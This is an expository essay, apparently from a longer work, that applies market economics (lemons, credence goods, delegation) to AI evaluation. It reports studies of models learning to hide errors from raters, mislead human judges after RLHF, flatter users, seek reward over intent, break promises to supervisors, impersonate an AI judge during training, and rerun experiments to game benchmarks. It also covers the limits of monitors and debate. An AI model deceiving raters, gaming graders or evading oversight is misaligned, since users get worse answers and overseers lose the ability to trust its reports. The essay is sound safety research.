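Erlei and Meub also ran the GPT market for 16 rounds. Prices fell, and by the fourth round almost every customer was trading, even when the experts were self-interested. But those experts kept giving nearly everyone the small treatment. Customers responded to low prices and largely ignored whether an expert had a reason to cheat.

When customers could recognize experts from earlier rounds, their total income fell from $160 to $55 with self-interested experts, well below the $102 they would have made by staying away. With experts who had no stated objective, it rose from $103 to $184. In Klein and Leffler's model, reputation works because customers leave a seller who cheats them, but these customers often stayed.

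The experts' objective mattered more than the rules or reputation. Markets whose experts had fairness or the joint payoff as an objective produced about $340 to $350 of a possible $384. With no rules, the other markets produced between about $150 and $320.

### What simulated markets can show

In a simulation, researchers can change one rule and keep everything else the same. The two studies provide good evidence that an instruction hidden from customers can determine whether they are cheated, and that competition between AI sellers does not reliably prevent this.

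These experiments are a weaker guide to how common cheating will be. Fifty markets filled with copies of one model are closer to 50 observations of the same person than to a sample of different traders. The results also depend heavily on the model. Under verifiability with no stated objective, no agents traded in the Claude market and all of them did in the GPT market. Both models are now well behind the best available. The prompts also described a game between "Player A" and "Player B" and told the model to find a strategy. Underhand play in such a game is weak evidence that the same model would cheat a patient.

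Whether AI is less honest than people depends on which people it is compared with. In Erlei's online experiment, 15 to 20% of human experts chose to overcharge. In the older laboratory data that Erlei and Meub used, human sellers overcharged in 79% of cases without rules or reputation, while GPT experts with no stated objective overcharged in 62%. However, the GPT experts provided too little treatment almost every time, and people did so in 73% of cases.

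Liability restored trade in every simulation, but the researchers modelled it by making it impossible for the expert to leave a problem uncured. A court would first have to establish that the expert had left a problem uncured, which is often the hardest part with a credence good.

### Cheap reports and expensive checks

Outside the laboratory, the curl project was flooded with AI-generated reports of security flaws. curl is a free program for transferring data, with billions of installations. The project used to pay a bounty to anyone who found a security flaw in it. Because the bounty was only for real flaws, people had little reason to spend hours writing up a false one. Language models removed most of that work. Suppose a report takes a minute to generate and has a 1% chance of earning $1,000. Each report is worth $10 to the sender on average, but 99 out of 100 fail, and each of those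 may take a maintainer hours to check.

In 2025 the curl project received many reports of flaws that did not exist. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes one that cited a nonexistent function and a crash that never happened. According to LWN, a news site about free software, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, tried several remedies. He required people to say whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. Shaming them in public helped only a little. The project, which was the buyer in this market, ended the bounty at the end of January 2026, whereas in Akerlof's market it is the good sellers who leave.

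The problem changed within weeks. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that false reports were no longer a problem. Reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, and 15 to 16% described a real vulnerability, at least as many as before the flood. Stenberg (2026) says in *ignore the slop* that by October all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI, and most were accurate.

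Ending the bounty may have discouraged people who were only after money, but that does not explain why so many good reports came in without a bounty. Developers from more than 20 other projects told Stenberg they saw the same trend, which points to better AI tools. But his poll was informal, and the two changes came so close together that curl's figures cannot separate their effects.

Better reports did not reduce the work, because a maintainer can dismiss an obvious invention quickly but may need hours or days to assess a plausible report. The project accepted no vulnerability reports in July, which Stenberg called possibly its best decision in a long while. In October, when about ten reports a day were coming in, the project began to handle all but the most serious ones in public so that outsiders could help. Stenberg (2026) explains this change in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the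 open*.

In November, an Anthropic service that scans free software sent curl 45 reports of vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers judged that five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the flaw it described. So 41 of the 45 reports described real defects, but only five counted as vulnerabilities, partly because the project had recently raised its standard for them.

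AI bug reports now often include a demonstration that triggers the bug. The demonstration proves that the bug exists, much as a laboratory report proves a product's quality before a sale. It does not show whether an attacker could use the bug to do harm, so maintainers still have to work that out for each report.

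## Human raters who cannot check what they approve

A curl maintainer who spends long enough on a bug report can usually find out whether the bug exists. People who rate AI answers often have only a few minutes and may never learn whether an answer was right. Their mistakes also spread further, because developers train models on their judgments.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of outputs from a model and pick the better one. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The standard theory assumes that a rater picks output A over output B with probability

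σ(β(G(A) − G(B))), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here G is what an output is worth to the rater, and β measures how consistently the rater picks the better one. If β is 1 and A is worth 2 more than B, the rater picks A about 88% of the time. With enough choices, a developer can infer G, apart from a constant that doesn't affect which output is best.

In market terms, the rater is the buyer, outputs are the goods, approval is the price and correctness is the hidden quality. A rater who cannot tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one approves both equally, just as buyers pay the same for good and bad cars, so the extra work of making an answer correct earns no extra approval. If the wrong answer looks even slightly better, training favors it, as in the earlier example of reviewers who approved convincing errors a little more often than good work.

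### How things look to the rater

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF produces when raters see only part of what happened. Let s be the full course of events and o(s) the part that the rater observes. From this the rater forms a belief B, which gives a probability to each course of events s′ that might lie behind the observation. The rater then judges by the expected value under that belief:

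G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) × G(s′), summed over all s′.

Ordinary RLHF assumes that raters have seen everything, so it learns G_obs instead of G, and training then maximizes how good outputs look to the raters.

In one of the paper's examples, an AI assistant has to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips, and the rater sees only a log. The assistant can use a setting that discards error messages but doesn't change the message a successful installation leaves in the log. If the log does not mention CUDA, the rater cannot tell whether the assistant never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error.

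In an invented example, the installation works half the time. Success is worth 10 to the user, a visible failure −5, and skipping the installation 0. A hidden failure is worth −8 because the user does not know that anything needs fixing. A rater who sees a log that doesn't mention CUDA thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure, and so values that log at 0.25 × −8 = −2.

| What the assistant does | True average value | How it looks to the rater |
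|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −2.0 |

The assistant learns to hide errors because that looks best to the rater, even though showing them serves the user best. With these figures, it would learn to show errors only if the rater put the chance of a hidden failure above 62.5%. Lang and colleagues calculated the corresponding threshold for their own figures, and assistants in simulations switched behavior at the predicted point.

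A rater who knew exactly how the assistant behaves would not be fooled, because they would value every silent log at −8 once the assistant began hiding errors. Akerlof's buyers have this kind of knowledge about sellers. Lang and colleagues consider that knowledge unrealistic for raters, and in their model the rater's belief stays the same whatever the assistant learns to do.

### Looking better than it is, or paying to look good

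Suspicious raters cause a different problem. In a second example, the assistant has to install NumPy, a Python library. A successful installation normally logs nothing, but the assistant can instead produce a long log that proves success but annoys the user.

Suppose that the installation works 90% of the time and that a failure always shows an error. A failure is worth −5, a quiet success is worth 10, and a success with a long log is worth 8. The last two columns show how each choice looks to a rater who, on seeing a silent log, thinks there is a 50% or 90% chance that the assistant installed NumPy.

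| What the assistant does | True average value | Rater 50% sure | Rater 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs quietly | 8.5 | 4.0 | 7.6 |
| Installs with a long log | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | 5.0 | 9.0 |

The suspicious rater gets the long log, and the trusting one gets no installation. Neither gets the best choice, the quiet installation, because skipping the installation leaves the same silent log without the risk of an error message.

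Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the trained policy (the model's way of behaving) with the truly best policy. Let J be a policy's true average value and J_obs its average value as the rater sees it. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the rater overestimates the value of what happened, and E⁻ the average amount by which the rater underestimates it.

- Deceptive inflation means that E⁺ and J_obs are both higher than under the best policy. The assistant that hides errors is an example.
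- Overjustification means that E⁻ and J are both lower than under the best policy. The assistant corrects an unfairly low opinion of its work, but at too high a price. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

They proved that a policy that looks best to the rater, but is not truly best, must show at least one of these failures. The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees, and that the truly best policy does not look equally good. The proof needs only one equation. How good a policy looks is its true value plus the overestimates minus the underestimates:

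J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

The trained policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. Either its E⁺ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its E⁻ is lower, which is overjustification.

These definitions do not depend on what the model knows or intends, and they give no estimate of how large the failure will be. The model of the rater is also simplified, since real people do not hold beliefs about every possible course of events or choose by a neat formula. Lang and colleagues argue that practical problems could be at least as bad as those in their model.

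A developer who knew exactly what raters believe could sometimes correct for those beliefs. Raters' choices contain enough information to recover the true values in the NumPy example, but not in the CUDA example. There, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was discarding errors, so the developer cannot learn from choices between logs how much a rater would mind. In four tests with a simulated rater, correcting for beliefs led to the best policy three times, and Lang and colleagues attributed one of those results to luck.

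### When an unreliable check is good enough

Raters do not have to be perfect for training to work. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) studies models trained on answers that an automatic checker marks right or wrong, with some mistakes. In its mathematical model, the outcome depends on a single number:

J = share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted.

(This J is a standard measure of a test's accuracy, unrelated to the J above.) Wrong answers take over if J is negative. If it is positive, they die out, and the checker's mistakes only slow this down. A checker that accepts 60% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones is therefore good enough, given time.

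J depends on which wrong answers the checker sees. In the earlier approval example, J was 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 for plain errors and 0.90 − 0.95 = −0.05 for convincing ones. The plain errors soon disappeared, and then only the second figure mattered. A developer who measures raters' accuracy before training the model may therefore overestimate their accuracy afterwards.

### An experiment with paid raters

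*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judged a model's answers before and after RLHF training. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge the answer and could consult the story. In a programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct and could run their own tests on it. Raters earned more for correct judgments.

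For the reading task, the researchers trained two versions of the model. One used a reward model built from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other used a general reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

The table shows how often raters approved wrong answers. To keep the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues counted only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

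| Task and reward | Change in overall approval, points | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, raters misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers to the reading questions, which is worse than chance. They tried at least as hard when judging the trained model. On programming, they spent slightly longer on its work and ran slightly more tests.

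Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent, and some supported the other answer. After training, the arguments were more coherent and their invented evidence was more persuasive. The model's faulty programs became harder to read and passed all the tests that raters wrote, whereas before training they usually failed the first one. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for being correct, its accuracy improved and it misled raters far less often, which supports their view that the original reward caused the problem.

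### A dispute about the setup

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll had planned to build on this experiment, but found problems in its code. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but during training the code cut them to 482, which usually removed the passage the model needed to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, without any of the story. When the three researchers repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

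They then ran a corrected version with the general reward model. They used a newer model that could read longer texts, let it reason before answering, and gave both models the full story. This time accuracy rose along with the reward. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore mattered a great deal, but the older model or the lack of reasoning must also have contributed to the original result.

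They also reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human ratings, so they could not test whether people would still have found wrong answers more convincing. They did not rerun the task-specific version that produced the 24-point rise, although its reward model also lacked the story. In the programming task, the code cut about 30% of the problem descriptions. This fault was less serious, and they were less sure that it explained the result.

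The original authors replied that cutting long texts is common in widely used training software, and that many companies cannot afford to avoid it. They had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. They still describe the misleading behavior as unintended, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

The reply is a better defense of the reward model than of the model that answered the questions. A judge who has not read the story is a realistic stand-in for a hurried rater. But a model that cannot see the relevant passage can only guess, so training could improve little except its persuasiveness. In market terms, the seller had few good cars to offer. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence about training on tasks a model cannot do, but poor evidence about how often ordinary RLHF teaches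 models to mislead. The critics agree that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, which they consider clear in theory, and they say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

### Feedback from users

Unlike paid raters, users are not asked to check anything. They press a thumbs-up button because an answer pleased them, and an answer can please them by flattering them or falsely reporting success.

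Carroll had studied this earlier with Marcus Williams and others, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained language models on the approval of simulated users and found that the models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive those users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, models learned to recognize and manipulate them while treating the rest properly. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations would mostly have seen good behavior. The simulated users were language models, so the study shows what this kind of training can teach, but not how real people would have reacted.

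A real case followed in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was markedly sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

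OpenAI had tested the update on a small share of users before the release, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company went by the favorable numbers. OpenAI made several changes at once, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from user ratings. Still, the episode shows that approval can rise while a model gets worse, even at a large developer that was looking for problems.

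### Models that side with the grader

The assistant in the CUDA example repeats whatever earned approval, and it can do this without knowing what a rater is. A more capable model may also work out what its grader rewards and aim for that, which researchers call reward-seeking. A grader is whatever scores the model's output, whether a person, a program or another model.

Reward-seeking differs from reward-hacking, which means earning a high reward through actions the designers did not intend. Meinke (2026) illustrates the difference in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. A program that controlled a boat in a video game learned to collect points by going in circles, which is reward-hacking by a system with no concept of a reward. A coding model that decides against cheating on a test only because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking, although it behaves as intended.

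As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a model that does what the developers intend will act alike and earn the same reward. The difference between them is a hidden type, like an insurance customer's risk. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to separate the two by changing what a model believes about its grader.

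The researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented news articles, memos and other documents, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader preferred one style of computer code and users preferred the opposite style. The other set reversed these preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style its own grader prefers, the model is reward-seeking. The grader and users had to disagree because a helpful model might otherwise adopt the grader's style on the assumption that users want it too. The researchers used training documents instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognize a test.

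To check the method, they applied it to models they had each trained to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time. They also applied it to a model that another group had trained to reward-hack. That model shifted toward the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version.

Højmark and colleagues then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often, while their preferences among the other parties changed little. In another test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that the task required it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewards finishing the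 task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

When both versions of the model believed that the grader rewarded honesty, the late version kept its promise more often than the early one. A developer who tested them only under that condition would conclude that training had made the model more honest. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports a similar pattern in a test where the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports.

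These versions of o3 are not the model that OpenAI released, and the tests mostly involve programming, where developers train models heavily and the signs of grading are easy to spot. The trend was stronger in some tests than in others. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it does not refute the result for o3, but it is a reason to doubt that all such training makes models reward-seeking.

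### Why traits spread in training

If some training runs produce reward-seeking and others do not, developers need to know which features of training make the difference. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. The aim is to replace verbal arguments about what training might favor with quantities that researchers can compare and test.

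A related approach borrows from biology. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which George Price introduced in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the frequency of genes. In its simplest form,

change in a trait's average = Cov(trait, reproductive success)/average reproductive success.

The formula for the average quality of cars on offer has the same form, with reproductive success replaced by the share of owners who sell. In training, reward takes the place of reproductive success. So a trait that the reward does not target can still spread if it tends to occur in outputs that earn more reward. The paper calls such traits hitchhikers.

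Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and 60% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones are long. Half of all answers are then long. If a grader rewards only correct answers and training removes the wrong ones, 60% of the remaining answers are long, although the grader never considered length. The same could happen with a confident tone or a habit of thinking about the grader.

Reward-seeking may have the further advantage of working on every kind of task. The essay *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to propose that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, enough variety lets such reasoning eventually dominate, even if it is very rare at the start.

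To see why, suppose, using invented figures, that a habit suited to one kind of task starts out 1,000 times as strong as reward-seeking, and that each round of practice strengthens whatever worked by 10%. After 100 rounds on a single kind of task, both have grown equally, so the habit is still 1,000 times as strong. If the 100 rounds are instead split evenly among ten kinds of task, each with its own habit, each habit gets ten rounds and grows 2.6-fold. Reward-seeking is practiced in all 100 rounds and grows almost 14,000-fold, which makes it about five times as strong as any of the habits. A sincere effort to do what the developers want would also work on every kind of task, so variety alone gives neither it nor reward-seeking an advantage over the other.

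Developers usually deal with a narrow shortcut by adding tasks on which it fails. Højmark and colleagues warn that this may not work against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts its grader can score as well on the new tasks as one that does what its developers intend.

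## How far the comparison with a market carries

A rater who approves answers without being able to check them is like a used-car buyer in that both reward what they can see. Their situations differ in most other respects, and these differences affect what damage to expect and which remedies can work.

### Raters are not buyers, and models are not sellers

Owners of good used cars keep them when the price is too low, but a language model can't withhold its good answers when they earn little approval, so nothing unravels in Akerlof's sense. Low approval instead changes what the model produces next, because training makes answers more or less common according to the approval they earned. This damage is harder to notice than the unravelling of a used-car market, which lowers prices and sales. In the earlier example of convincing errors, the approval rate rose from 70% to 92% while those errors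 grew to half of all work.

Akerlof's buyers know the average quality of the cars on offer and pay no more than that quality is worth. They miss good trades, but they don't overpay on average. Raters usually don't know the average quality of the outputs from the model they are judging, so the main danger is too much approval rather than too little trade. Lang and colleagues point out that a rater who knew the model's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would judge it correctly without seeing the output, because the rater could work out the output's average value from the policy alone.

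A rater who knew the average quality of a model's answers, but could not check each one, could still reward improvement. Akerlof's buyers know the average quality of used cars but cannot do the same, because an owner who improves his car shares the reward with all the other sellers. A single model produces all the answers, so when its habits improve, the average rises by the full amount, and a rater who knew the average perfectly would reward the whole improvement. Ordinary training does not provide this reward, because it scores answers one at a time by how they look. Raters would also have to keep relearning the model's habits as training changed them.

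A car's quality is fixed before its owner offers it for sale, whereas training changes the quality of a model's outputs. The trainer's problem is therefore closer to moral hazard than to adverse selection. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) applies the economics of delegation to AI. Employees have interests of their own, but an AI system's objectives come from its designers, and LaCroix argues that conflict arises because nobody can specify an objective completely and correctly. Hidden types matter again once training is over, because a customer or an auditor faces a finished model and can't directly see whether it is, for example, reward-seeking.

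Unlike a car buyer, developers can also run a model many times on the same question, test it on problems with known answers, and retrain or discard it. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) warns that the usual remedies for problems of delegation (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) may not work on AI agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. Retraining can partly replace incentives and penalties, but only after someone has noticed a fault, so monitoring remains the weak point. These powers also belong to the developer. A user who gets a convincing wrong answer lacks that access to the model, just as a car buyer lacks access to the previous owner's repair bills.

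### Why the inefficiency theorem does not apply to training

Greenwald and Stiglitz's proof relies on prices, payments that compensate households, and people who have already made their best choice. A training run has no prices or household budgets, and the proof's envelope step fails because a half-trained model has not yet reached the best choice by any measure. The theorem therefore does not show that some small change to the reward would almost always help. It is more relevant to the market for AI systems, which has prices and budgets.

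The comparison still holds for the effect that remains once everything else in the proof has canceled, the effect on average quality. Suppose, with invented figures, that a correct answer is worth 10 to a user, a convincing error −10 and an honest "I don't know" 2. If a share e of the answers that look right are wrong, an answer that looks right is worth on average

10 − 20e.

Approving an answer that looks right is worth 8 on average when 10% of such answers are wrong, and 4 when 30% are. Above 40%, the user would be better off with "I don't know", even though most answers that look right are correct until errors reach 50%. Each convincing error lowers the value of approving any answer that looks right, including the correct ones. Ordinary training leaves this effect out, much as a car owner does, because it treats the reward for answers that look a certain way as fixed while changing what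 share of them are correct.

A developer can try to correct for this by paying for more thorough checks or by rewarding honest admissions of ignorance. Only experiments can show whether a correction works. The developer's task is easier than the government's in one way, because a developer does not have to compensate anyone for the answers that training removes. A used-car subsidy leaves some owners worse off, and the government cannot tell which ones to compensate.

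### Whether evaluation can keep up

An agency rent is what an agent gains because its employer cannot fully monitor it. The economist Robin Hanson argues that research on these rents is strong evidence against the idea that delegating work to very capable AI would cause enormous losses. In economic models of delegation, the rents are usually modest, and competition between agents can keep them low. But these models typically assume that the employer knows every action the agent could take, so they don't cover cases where an agent finds one the employer never thought of. Competition also helps less if the agents are copies of one AI model and share its faults. An employer can limit the loss by no longer delegating, but only after realizing that delegation is doing harm, which may never happen with a credence good.

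In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute give a more specific reason for pessimism. They examine a plan in which AI agents research the safety of the next, more capable generation of agents, ending with an estimate of how likely the new agents are to be secretly pursuing goals of their own. They argue that this estimate could be convincing and disastrously wrong even if no agent sabotages the work.

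A task is crisp if success is verifiable and experts agree on the answer, and fuzzy if it lacks clear criteria. Recognizing a bus in a photograph is fuzzy but easy to judge. It is much harder to judge what a laboratory test of honesty implies about a model's behavior after release, and people make systematic mistakes on tasks like this. Training a model on reviewers' approval leaves mainly the mistakes that reviewers miss. Some mistakes will also be ones that a human would be unlikely to make. For example, an AI doing research might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it.

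Errors may also be correlated. Suppose that ten papers support the claim that a model is safe, and that each has a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, but one in ten if they all rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false. Agents that share training data and methods are likely to make the same mistakes, and a reviewer who counts their papers as separate evidence will be far too confident.

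In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes. Physicists, for example, gave up the luminiferous ether, the medium they thought carried light, after experiments and a better theory. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research cannot rely on this, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. Their argument is about future systems, and they acknowledge that many errors in current AI research are still fairly easy to catch.

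There is already evidence of correlated errors among AI judges. *SLMJury* (2026) tested whether panels of language models judge the correctness of answers better than single models. The best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%. If each of K judges is wrong with probability ε, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the variance of the panel's error is proportional to

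ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ]/K.

Averaging the judgments of a panel of 100 reduces the error variance to 1% of a single judge's if the judges' errors are independent, but only to about 80% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. The strongest judges in the study shared most of their mistakes, so adding more of them made almost no difference.

Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, partly because people can evaluate the process behind a piece of work as well as the work itself. Someone who cannot follow a string theory textbook can still ask who wrote and reviewed it. Similarly, a developer can study how an AI model behaves on tasks that people can check, look for signs of deception inside it, and use both to judge how far to trust it on other tasks.

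The two kinds of evidence depend on each other. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent and Bob probably couldn't have invented it. If Bob were superintelligent, the same story would prove little. Spence's condition for a signal applies here, since a good story is evidence of innocence only if it is harder for the guilty to produce. As models improve, polish and consistency become weaker evidence that an answer is correct, and knowing how the developer trained the model matters more.

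### Setting one AI against another

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend against an equally capable opponent that has an incentive to expose it. The judge only has to recognize a fault once the opponent has pointed it out, rather than find it unaided.

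Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this on little-known scientific and technological developments. Judges chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The study involved 507 people in all and aimed to have about half the judges start with a false belief about the topic. In a comparison condition, a single AI argued for either the true or the false answer, and the judge could question it.

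| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, one AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate helped people, while a single adviser did not. But even after a debate, individual judges did only moderately better than the 50% they would have got by guessing. As in the earlier model of an unreliable checker, a small advantage over chance can be enough for training, but only if judges keep that advantage on the errors that training selects for. The debaters in this experiment had not been trained to persuade these judges.

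Style can also influence a judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon, extra length or logical fallacies. This moved verdicts toward that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it accused the real culprit. The researchers had kept only manipulations that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so a random selection might have had less effect. Debaters trained to win could find stronger manipulations. If both sides learned the same tricks, the effects might partly cancel, but the study did not test this.

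When the judge is an AI model, the benefit of a critic depends on what the judge does with the criticism. In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model solved programming or logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with its answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, reducing the share of wrong answers that the judge approved by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once a critic had spoken. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense, because a critic is most useful when it shows the judge a fault that the judge would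 otherwise miss.

These experiments left the models unchanged. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model on difficult mathematics problems and rewarded it according to the votes of a weaker AI judge. They knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of its solutions included text that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's assessments became shorter and more superficial. The researchers then trained the same model to also play a critic, with a reward for convincing the judge that solutions were wrong. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.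 Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, which matters more in practice than the small gain of two points, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because the judge favored length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, though they left less room to explain a subtle error. Even with these limits, by late in training the critic had almost stopped admitting that a solution was correct. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the debaters. They have not shown that debate works on questions without an objective answer, where developers need it most.

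### Safety research that a benchmark can score

Some safety research has a measurable result. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used Claude Opus 4.8 to run a team of AI researchers that worked on reducing ten known faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and reward-hacking. The AI researchers proposed training methods, tried them and saw the scores, but not the test questions. A separate program checked each method's code before training, and a further benchmark, unknown to the AI researchers, tested whether the improvement was real.

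The best methods improved the models on all ten faults, and the improvements held up on the hidden benchmarks. Chen and colleagues report that these methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward-hacking) of the gap between the original score and a perfect one. On the seven faults for which experienced human researchers had submitted ideas, the best AI method beat the best human one. But the human researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the best AI result was selected from roughly 150 attempts and partly reflects luck.

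Some of the AI researchers tried to exploit that luck. Monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and two thirds of these involved rerunning the same method in the hope of a better score. None of the 39 produced a method that the paper reports as a success. The monitors may have missed subtler cheating.

The benchmark may also have missed some harm to the models' general abilities. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged these abilities, but their tests were too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten winning methods lowered the score for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The method that did best against reward-hacking lowered the mathematics score by 10 points. Each drop could be chance, but the fact that all ten methods lowered the instruction-following score suggests real harm. As with the surgeons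 who turned away risky patients, the published measure improved while something less closely measured probably got worse.

This study does not refute Bowkis and colleagues, nor is it presented as a refutation. These faults were chosen because a benchmark, rather than a person's impression, could show whether a method worked. The study is good evidence that AI can do useful safety research of this kind, but it provides little evidence about research that nobody knows how to score.

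### Cheap proof, delayed evidence or neither

Hidden quality does least harm where outputs are easy to verify. In mathematics, a program called a proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules, so a false proof fails however convincing it looks. Developers can therefore train a model on proof-checking results without asking raters. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended and that the result is worth having. Software tests offer weaker protection, because a program can pass every test and still be wrong, as the RLHF experiment with student programmers showed.

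For other work, such as forecasts and business plans, evidence of quality comes later, when people see the results. Reputation and liability can then reward quality, as they can with experience goods, but luck also affects the results and slow feedback is difficult to train on. Carlsmith suggests shortening the wait by training a model only on data from before a certain date and asking it to predict later events whose outcomes people already know. Waiting is a poor option when the first clear evidence of a mistake could be a catastrophe.

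The comparison with a market for credence goods fits best where people have neither proof nor timely evidence. Carlsmith places philosophy, some political debates and parts of safety research here, because people can evaluate them only by thinking and arguing, and often still disagree. He hopes that AI can first do much of the safety research that experiments can check, and that developers can use the results to improve how they evaluate the rest.

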